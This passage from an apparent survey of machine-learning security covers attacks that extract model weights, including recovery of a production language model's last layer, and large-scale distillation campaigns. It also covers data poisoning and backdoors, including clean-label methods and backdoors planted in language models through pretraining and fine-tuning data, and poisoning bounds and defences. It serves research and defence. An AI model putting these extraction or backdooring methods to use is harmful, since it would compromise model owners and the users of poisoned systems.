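For a network with one hidden layer, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 12 per parameter. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used more queries but recovered the weights far more precisely. It extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters with 3 million queries in under an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000004. A network with two hidden layers and only 4,020 parameters took 370,000 queries, or about 92 per parameter.

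Deeper networks were harder to copy than some published results suggest. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports recovering a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the attacker had already found the sizes of the weights and needed only their signs. In practice, existing methods for finding the sizes failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several causes of this failure and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons, using only queries. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the victim's.

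If the victim returns only a label, the attacker can't measure slopes but can still find the boundary between two labels. This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first such attack and used it on networks of up to 100,000 parameters, but its running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a faster method and reports extracting nearly a million parameters. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a neuron that is almost always on produces hardly any bends, and that finding one of these bends becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Its solution is to work out that neuron's weights from its effect on later layers.

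Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that the million-parameter experiment relied on access to the network's internals to find the signs. They then carried out the whole attack on ordinary trained networks using only labels. The networks were tiny classifiers for digits and clothing, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Copying a network with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, and copying one with six took about 106 billion. The two extra layers added only 4% to the number of parameters but multiplied the queries by 20. The copies agreed with the originals at least 98% of the time, but the researchers measured this on random noise, not real images.

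Making 5.3 billion queries to copy a digit classifier would cost about $530,000 at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, though a student could train such a classifier on a laptop. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some networks are impractical to recover by any method. A small network can return zero for everything except one narrow combination of inputs, which the attacker has to find to copy the network's behaviour. Four pixels with 256 brightness levels each have 4.3 billion possible combinations.

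These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's design and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network calculates with 64-bit precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the attacks don't apply to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit numbers. However, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists several attacks from 2026 that extend the methods to convolutional networks, which process images in small patches. Extracting such a network remains an open problem when it keeps only the largest value from each patch and returns only a label.

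### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of a production language model from its answers. Nobody has published a way to recover a whole one. The last layer turns a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The layer computes them by multiplying the hidden state by W, a table of parameters with a row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers.

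This difference in size reveals h, the width of the hidden layer. Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two. Each response contains five logits, but every response is a mixture of the same two columns of W. After two independent responses, any further response is a combination of those two. An attacker who doesn't know the width can therefore keep collecting responses until new ones add nothing, then count the independent ones. In matrix form, n responses make up a table

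Q = WH

where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q, which is its number of independent columns, can't be larger than h, and with enough varied prompts it almost always equals h.

Computers round their results, so real responses are never exact combinations of each other. The researchers instead looked for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they measured a width of 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768, they measured 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

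The same responses also reveal W, but only up to a linear transformation. For any invertible h × h matrix G, a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹g produces exactly the same logits as one with last layer W and hidden states g, so an attacker can't tell the two apart with any number of queries.

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this to bring other tokens into the top five and calculate their logits, four per query. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, getting all the logits for one prompt takes 12,500 queries. If the model is 1,000 wide, the attacker needs the logits for about 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million queries. Many of these queries were cheap because they were very short.

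| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, so those costs are estimates. The last layer is also a small part of a language model. In the largest LLaMA of that generation, it held about 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%.

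OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, either blocking the attack or making it more expensive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further. It describes how the shape of the set of responses narrows the unknown transformation G to a rotation or reflection, and shows that the responses can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one. This exposes a fact about the model's design but falls far short of recovering its remaining parameters.

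### Distillation and the campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes an extraction attack when someone uses it to copy a model without the owner's permission, though it never reveals the original model's parameters. The new model can have a completely different design, and its developer may not want an exact copy. They may only want their own model to write better code, and can train it on answers from several chatbots.

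NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling other companies' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges.

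That is far fewer queries than Ito and colleagues needed for a tiny digit classifier, but each chatbot answer is much more useful because it may contain a whole program or a worked solution. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. A few billion tokens is a small amount compared with the 260 billion that Souly and colleagues used for pretraining, but it has a much larger effect in post-training. The agencies list fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning among the things the companies wanted.

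The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale of these campaigns and to the companies' use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use. They also claim that distillation is central to the companies' AI development. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...". In the same report, a US official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for China's progress in catching up, while two people who know the Chinese developers thought it was only one of several reasons.

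The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The dates may be careless mistakes, but they are a reason not to treat every item in the advisory's list of models as established.

### What defences do to the number of queries

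The most obvious defence is to return labels without scores. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker then needs, averaged over several datasets.

| Victim model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, more than two classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

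The labels-only copy of the neural network was also slightly worse, agreeing with the original on 99.16% of test inputs instead of more than 99.9%. An attacker who accepted 99% agreement with a two-class model needed 827 queries rather than 2,050. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, even 108,200 queries would have cost only $54. Hiding scores multiplies the number of queries needed by 20 to 100, but copying small models cost so little that this may not deter anyone.

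For language models, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found that hiding log-probabilities raised the number of queries needed per logit from 0.25 to 3.7. Stopping users from adjusting logits would block their attack completely, but some customers use that feature to control what the model writes. Neither change does much to prevent distillation, because the distiller trains on the text the model writes.

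Rounding the scores does little to protect logistic regression. In the example with two features, scores rounded to two decimal places would be 0.12, 0.50 and 0.27. The attacker would calculate a bias of −1.99 and weights of 1.99 and 1.00, instead of −2, 2 and 1. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places made no difference to their attacks on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks using only labels. Rounding is much more effective against attacks that recover a deep network's parameters, because small errors in the first layer grow in every later layer.

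Services can also refuse incomplete queries, which leave some features blank. This makes decision trees harder to copy. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and the response to an incomplete query can reveal which question comes next. Without incomplete queries, copying a tree for tax data took 101,057 queries instead of 29,609, and copying a smaller credit-scoring tree took 1,722 instead of 1,150.

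Account limits don't reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but they force the attacker to use more time or more accounts. They can't stop an attack that needs only 41 queries. If a service allows 1,000 queries per account per day, an attack that needs 20 million takes 100 days with 200 accounts. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues considered limiting the adjusted queries for each prompt, but the provider would have to track prompts across all its users, which raises privacy problems. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies already avoid account limits by sharing bulk subscriptions and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

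The agencies therefore recommend that AI companies share information about suspicious activity so they can recognise a campaign that runs through several providers. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which makes each query less useful. But they say distillers already check the quality of the responses they collect to detect such countermeasures.

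## What a poisoner must know about the victim

A poisoner usually has to act before the model is trained, so unlike someone who attacks a finished model, they can't study its final parameters. They may still know the model's architecture (the design of the network), the training recipe, the other training data, how examples get their labels and, for a chatbot, the format in which it will receive prompts. How much of this an attack needs varies a great deal, and depends mostly on whether the attacker chooses the labels.

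### Attackers who choose the labels

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data. Their main victim was DeepID, a face recognition network, which they trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. To make the network identify anyone wearing a particular accessory as one chosen person, the attacker adds pictures to the training data of various people wearing it, all labelled with the chosen person's name. With 57 such pictures, or about 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

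A narrower backdoor took only five pictures, all slightly noisy copies of one photograph and all labelled with someone else's name. In all ten trials, the network gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to new noisy copies of it.

The attacker doesn't need to know the network because the attack works mainly through the labels. Training pushes the network to fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. The poisoned pictures show different people under the same name, and the accessory is the only thing they share, so the easiest way to fit them is to associate the accessory with that name. Most networks that can tell 1,283 faces apart can probably learn this association too.

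The attacker in this experiment knew a little more than the threat model suggests. Chen and colleagues made the poison from images they had kept out of the training set, but those images came from the same collection and were aligned in the same way. The poison was also a much larger share of the chosen person's images than of the whole dataset. The collection averages about 470 images per person, so adding 57 poisoned images would make them roughly a tenth of the images with that person's name.

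The hardest requirement is control of the labels. Chen and colleagues consider an insider on the team that collects the data. An outsider can sometimes control labels too, for instance by buying an expired domain that an image collection still links to and replacing the picture there, so that the old caption labels the new picture. But many attackers can supply examples without controlling how the victim labels them.

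### Poison with correct labels

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls an attack "corrupted-label" if the attacker can set the labels and "clean-label" if the legitimate trainer sets them. The attack on SpamBayes was clean-label, because staff would correctly mark the attacker's emails as spam. A clean-label attack can go undetected even if someone checks every label, but it is harder to design because the attacker needs correctly labelled examples that still teach the model something false.

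Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by matching features. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer then chooses a label based on them. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. They start from an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and look for a picture x that minimises

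‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features for x. The first term makes the poison's features resemble the fish's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the dog. The number β sets the balance between them. A person who sees the poison labels it "dog", which is correct. During training, the classifier learns that features like these mean "dog", and it then applies the same label to the target. The attacker never has to alter the target, so this attack needs no trigger.

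Shafahi and colleagues tested their attack on a copy of Inception v3 already trained on ImageNet, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned image among 1,801 was enough in all 1,099 attempts. The attacker knew the network's parameters but not the training images, which is plausible when a company builds on a network that anyone can download. But this victim was unusually easy to poison. Its last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. The researchers say a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

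A single poison failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, because the features changed during training and the network learned to tell the poison from the target. The researchers then used 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, and blended a faint copy of the target into each one. This succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes.

Feature matching also depends on having the right network, because two networks can compute very different features for the same picture. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore makes the poison against several surrogate networks at once, so that it might also work on a victim the attacker hasn't seen.

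Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, match gradients instead of features. At each training step, the software computes the gradient of the loss and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient for the target with the attacker's wrong label, and h the combined gradient for the correctly labelled poisons. The attacker makes small changes to the poisons to minimise

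1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If it is close to 1, every step that helps the network learn the poisons also pushes it towards the wrong answer for the target. Demontis and colleagues use a similar cosine to analyse how evasion attacks transfer, but here the two gradients need to stay aligned for most of training. Although the attacker aligns them only for the parameters of one trained surrogate, Geiping and colleagues found that the alignment stayed positive throughout when they trained a victim from scratch.

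The attacker in this study knows the architecture of the victim's model but not its starting parameters or the random choices made in training. The researchers altered 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, or about 640, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered dataset gave the target image the attacker's chosen label 80% of the time. The attacker can use a public model as a surrogate for the victim's when making the poison, which took less than four hours of graphics processor time. The researchers estimate that an earlier method would have needed more than 500 days.

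The attack's success also depends on how the victim trains. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack always worked on victims that trained on the images unchanged. Randomly cropping and flipping images during training, as many developers do, cut the success rate to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kinds of changes while making the poison. An attacker who doesn't know the training recipe can therefore do well by assuming that the victim follows standard practice.

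### How well clean-label attacks survive new conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced four clean-label attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. One attack is the feature matching of Shafahi and colleagues. Another, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. The other two plant backdoors. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, with a dash where the original conditions already included the change.

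| Condition | Feature matching | Surrounding the target | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training recipe | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | – | 80% | 18% |
| Changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from a separate dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
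| Victim's architecture unknown | 4% | 16% | – | 2% |

Every attack's success rate fell to 12% or less under at least one condition, but not always because the attacker knew too little. Feature matching succeeded only 4% of the time on ResNet-18 whether or not the attacker knew the architecture, so the original network was easier to poison. The clean-label backdoor's success rate reached 86% without knowledge of the architecture, then fell to almost zero under a standard training recipe. Missing knowledge better explains the drop for the second attack, which went from 88% to 16% when the attacker made the poison on the wrong architecture.

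Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a common benchmark with the same data, limits and training for every attack. In one test, the attacker poisons 25 of 2,500 images and the victim retrains only the last layer. The best attack, a later version of feature matching, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's own feature layers and 8.5% of the time on two other architectures. In a test with 500 poisons among 50,000 images and training from scratch, gradient matching succeeded most often, at 26%, and no other attack reached 3%.

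Attacks without a trigger also require the attacker to know the exact input the model will later receive. When the researchers flipped the target picture left to right, feature matching fell from 92% to 7%. Someone who wanted a security camera to miss their car would have to predict the exact frame the camera will record. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker can add the trigger to any input they choose.

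### Removing one kind of knowledge at a time

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) offers a more systematic way to describe what an attacker knows and can do. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Features are the input properties that the attacker knows the model uses. The algorithm dimension covers the model's design and training, instances are the training examples that the attacker has, and leverage is the set of input properties that the attacker can change.

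A clean-label attack called StingRay was tested on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on Drebin, a detector of Android malware. StingRay takes examples that already have the label the attacker wants, copies some of the target's properties into them, and keeps adding them to the training data until a surrogate model misclassifies the target. The table shows how often the victim then made the same mistake when the attacker was limited in one dimension.

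| Limited dimension | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| Features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Instances | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Leverage | 70–78% | 32% |

Hiding features did by far the most to protect the malware detector. The detector uses 545,333 features, such as the permissions that an app requests. An attacker who knew only a fifth of them built a surrogate on which 79% of attacks worked, but just 3% worked on the real detector. The attacker could not have known this in advance. A company that keeps some of its features secret may therefore be better protected than one that hides its choice of algorithm.

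The image classifier was vulnerable whatever the attacker lacked, probably because a surrogate trained on only the middle of each picture still learns much the same things. But the experiment also gave the attacker unusual control. The researchers updated a network they had already trained, using batches of 32 images, and the attacker supplied at least four images in each batch. Shafahi and colleagues object that this may be unrealistic, since a poisoner can rarely decide which examples the victim processes together. The results for images may therefore understate how much the attacker's knowledge matters.

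Leverage mattered a lot when the victim combined data from several sources. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could write posts but not edit the databases, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time.

A clean-label attacker can't be sure of getting the label they need, either. Drebin's labels came from antivirus products, so the researchers submitted thousands of modified apps to the same products. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals the products still considered harmless, 89% kept the harmless label. An attacker would therefore lose only about one poison in nine this way.

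### The attacks compared

| Attack and victim | What the attacker knows | Sets labels? | Poison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one photograph | The task and the names in use | Yes | 5 images (0.001%) | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, accessory | The task and the names in use | Yes | 57 images (0.01%) | About 90% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer retrained | All parameters of the feature layers | No | 1 image (0.06%) | 100% |
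| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers retrained | All starting parameters | No | 50 images (0.1%) | About 60% |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | Architecture | No | About 640 images (0.05%) | 80% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Architecture | No | 500 images (1%) | 45% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Only a quite different architecture | No | 500 images (1%) | 8% |
| Suciu and colleagues, malware | Everything | No | 77 apps on average (0.09%) | 50% |
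| Suciu and colleagues, malware | 60% of the features | No | 51 apps on average (0.06%) | 12% |

The attacks have different goals, so the rows don't form a ranking. For example, a backdoor that anyone can trigger by wearing an accessory is more useful to most attackers than a mistake on one photograph. Even so, the attackers who chose the labels needed less knowledge and a smaller share of the data than any of the clean-label attackers.

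### Making up for missing knowledge

More poison doesn't help much if the attacker has the wrong surrogate. In the benchmark's test with 2,500 images, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of feature-matching poisons to 250, as many images as one whole class contained. The success rate reached 93% on the attacker's own network but only 17% on other architectures. Extra poison was useful when it was made on several architectures at once and so didn't depend on the quirks of one network. The success rate in the black-box test then rose from 19.5% with 50 poisoned images to 69% with 250.

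Several surrogates work best when one of them resembles the victim. On CIFAR-10, the poison Geiping and colleagues made with ResNet-18 surrogates succeeded only 7% or 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. Including VGG11 networks among the surrogates raised this to 35%. An attacker who can list the likely architectures therefore doesn't need to know which one the victim will choose, though each surrogate takes computing time.

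Larger, more visible changes to the poisoned data also help the attacker, up to a point. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the original feature matching method often left visible distortions, and its success rate fell from 92% to 7% when they limited the changes to 8/255. But Geiping and colleagues allowed changes of 32/255 when they attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing its design, and the wrong label was the model's first choice in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five choices every time.

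Attackers who set the labels can make their poison harder to notice, but they then need more of it. Chen and colleagues made the accessory so faint in the training pictures that a person would hardly notice it. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack then succeeded only 7.25% of the time for one accessory, but with 577 it succeeded more than 90% of the time for every accessory they tried.

### What changes with language models

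Someone whose writing ends up in pretraining data is in much the same position as an attacker who sets the labels. In pretraining, the label is the next token in the text, so the writer supplies both the input and the label. This may be why Souly and colleagues could plant backdoors with 250 documents without matching features or gradients.

An attacker who plants text on web pages may not know the format of the prompts that the finished model will receive. Chatbot software wraps each message in a fixed layout, called a chat template, which a web page is unlikely to reproduce. The attack can still work, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from documents in other formats carried over to the template. Some triggers do depend on the format, such as the one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which is the length of the input instead of its wording. The attacker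 has to know the format of the fine-tuning data and estimate how many tokens an input contains. Triggering the backdoor at an exact length requires more precise knowledge of the prompt format and of how the model splits text into tokens.

Knowledge also helps an attacker choose which examples to poison. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B with the same clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples, changing only which examples they poisoned. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most studies pick the examples at random, so they can badly underestimate what a well-informed attacker could do with the same number of poisoned examples.

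The results of trial attacks turned out to be more useful than the model's parameters. Earlier methods mostly use white-box access to estimate how much each example would help, then take the best ones. But the model may learn the same thing from two strong examples, so the best individual examples don't always make the best set. Muhamed and colleagues instead ran a few hundred trial attacks, recorded only how often each succeeded, and trained a small model to predict which sets would work. This beat the strongest of the earlier methods by 30 percentage points on average. It also worked on Kimi K2.5, which they could fine-tune only through its provider's service.

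An outsider would find these rehearsals hard to copy exactly, because each one fine-tunes the victim's base model on the victim's clean data plus the poison. They could use a similar model and similar data, and predictions from small trial runs did carry over to full-scale fine-tuning. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), an attacker targeting image classifiers knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training and chooses examples with a public model, but has the entire clean training set and sets the labels.

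## The share of data needed to make a model worse overall

Indiscriminate poisoning has to change a model's answers to many ordinary inputs, and the training data usually contain many correct examples of such inputs. The more correct examples the data contain, the more poisoned examples the attacker needs to outweigh them. The share of the data that is poisoned is therefore a more natural measure here than the number of poisoned examples.

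### The smallest share that can hide the truth

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li worked out how much poisoned data makes accurate learning impossible for any algorithm. In their model, an attacker replaces each training example with probability b and can put anything in its place. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm.

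The proof is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Suppose two possible rules for the company's spam filter agree about all mail except emails about invoices, which make up a fraction e of genuine mail. Under rule A these emails are legitimate, and under rule B they are spam. If rule A is correct, genuine invoice emails labelled "legitimate" make up (1 − b)e of the training data, and the attacker spends their whole share, b, on invoice emails labelled "spam". If rule B is correct, the attacker does the reverse. The two situations produce exactly the same training data when

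b = (1 − b)e

which rearranges to

b = e / (1 + e)

At that rate, the invoice emails are split evenly between the two labels, whichever rule is correct. An algorithm can only guess which rule that is, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies a fraction e of genuine mail.

For an error of 1%, the bound b is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. In 10,000 training emails, the attacker needs 99 poisoned ones to match the 99 genuine invoice emails among the other 9,901. In a million emails, they need about 9,900. Collecting more data doesn't help the company, because the number of poisoned emails grows in proportion to the number of genuine invoice emails. Even below the bound, learning takes more examples as the poison rate approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that part of the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the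 poison rate and the bound, so halving the gap quadruples that part.

Random label errors do much less harm than deliberate ones. Many efficient algorithms can be adapted to handle random label errors at any error rate clearly below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). If 1% of all labels are wrong at random, about 99% of the invoice emails still have the right label, whereas a poisoner can concentrate the entire 1% on the emails where wrong labels do the most harm.

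Kearns and Li also show that some poisoning can be tolerated. When there are finitely many possible rules, picking the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples keeps the error below e, provided the poisoned share b is less than e/4 and the sample is large enough. For an error of 1%, a poisoned share under 0.25% is therefore tolerable in principle, though searching through all the rules may take impractically long. Algorithms that learn from examples of only one class tolerate far less. If the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, drawn from n yes-or-no features, they can tolerate less than e/(n − 1), which is under 0.01% for 101 features and an error of 1%.

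### Inputs with no clean evidence

In the derivation, e is how often the disputed inputs occur in clean data. Kearns and Li don't discuss backdoors, but their formula suggests that if a phrase occurs in one genuine document in a million, an attacker needs to poison only about one document in a million to make its meaning ambiguous. If the phrase never occurs in the clean data, there is no clean evidence to outweigh, so the bound falls to zero. The attacker still needs enough examples for the model to learn the trigger, but the argument gives no reason for that number to grow with the training set. This would fit the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found was needed.

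The inference is not certain, because clean examples without the trigger still give the model some evidence about how to classify inputs that contain it. A filter that has never seen a phrase will normally ignore it and judge the rest of the email. But *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) supports the inference. It shows that a backdoor's success depends on the poison rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. A trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can work. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every clean photograph, brightening it slightly produces a picture unlike any of them.

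### From a hundred digits to full training sets

Kearns and Li's bound applies to the best possible algorithm, and ordinary ones can do much worse. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The examples nearest the boundary fix its position, so one well-placed example can move it a long way. The researchers took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's errors. They assumed the attacker knew the algorithm and all the training data.

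With 100 clean training images, adding a single poisoned one raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. At that poison rate, about 1%, the bound guarantees the attacker an error of only about 1%. But the researchers picked these runs as examples. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that, in an experiment with several poisoned images, reaching the same error took at least 4–6% of the training data.

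*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) extended poisoning attacks to classifiers with more than two classes. Poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error of a logistic regression model. When the attacker targeted the digit 8, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error rate for that digit from about 20% to 50%.

These attacks did far less damage to neural networks with full training sets. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) compared several attacks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In each case the attacker added 3% poisoned data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

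| Attack | Logistic regression | Simple neural network | Convolutional network | Computing time for the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, no optimisation | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | None |
| The 2017 attack | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 hours |
| The 2022 paper's own attack | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 hours |

Training set size explains part of the difference. When the researchers kept the poison rate at 3% and enlarged the training set, both the 2017 attack and an older one on support vector machines became less effective. The poison rate is therefore an imperfect measure even for indiscriminate poisoning, and experiments with a few hundred examples overstate the harm the same rate does to a model trained on a large dataset.

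Attack emails ruined the SpamBayes spam filter when they were 1% of the training emails, but they were so long that they made up most of the training text. SpamBayes is therefore less of an exception than the 1% figure suggests.

### Parameters that poison can't reach

Researchers may not have found the best attacks on neural networks, but Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) argue in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that such attacks also face a real barrier. They start with a set of harmful parameters and ask how much poisoned data would make the victim model learn them. Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so the poison's gradients must cancel those of the clean data at those parameters.

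For logistic regression, a single example can contribute only so much to this. Measured along the direction of the target parameters w, its gradient can't go below about −0.28, however extreme the example. If the clean data have an average gradient of c in that direction, and c is positive, the attacker needs at least

c / 0.28

poisoned examples for every clean one. If c is 0.028, for instance, the poison must be at least 10% of the size of the clean dataset. With less than that, no poison of any kind can produce those parameters.

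Least-squares regression, which predicts a number rather than a class, has no such threshold if the attacker can submit any values. In the simplest case, an average, one absurd house price in a list of thousands can move the result as far as the attacker likes. Checking that values are plausible removes most of this advantage, but it does little against normal-looking images used to attack a classifier.

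Lu and colleagues also compared poisoning with overwriting a model's parameters directly. Changing the convolutional network's parameters by 50% of their overall size lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points. The 2022 poisoning attack changed them by 74% but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Very harmful parameters therefore exist close to the clean ones, but training with 3% poisoned data did not produce them. The researchers then designed an attack to make training produce such parameters. It does considerably more damage than earlier attacks, so the figures in the table above do not show the most damage poisoning can do.

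Poisoning can do more damage to larger networks and on harder tasks. Lu and colleagues cite an accuracy loss of 5.54 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with 3% of the training data poisoned. That loss might matter to a company whose rival sells a slightly better product, but it is small for an attack that requires controlling 3% of a large training set.

### Many devices training one model

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to a small sample of devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into the shared model. Google has used this method to train the model that predicts the next word on its Gboard keyboard. Anyone who controls a device can poison the data on it or, with deeper access, send a made-up update.

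Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that this means 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who sends false updates, because sending false updates requires breaking into each device. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones. At their suggested $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million.

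They tested both attackers against a server that simply averages the updates, with no defence.

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

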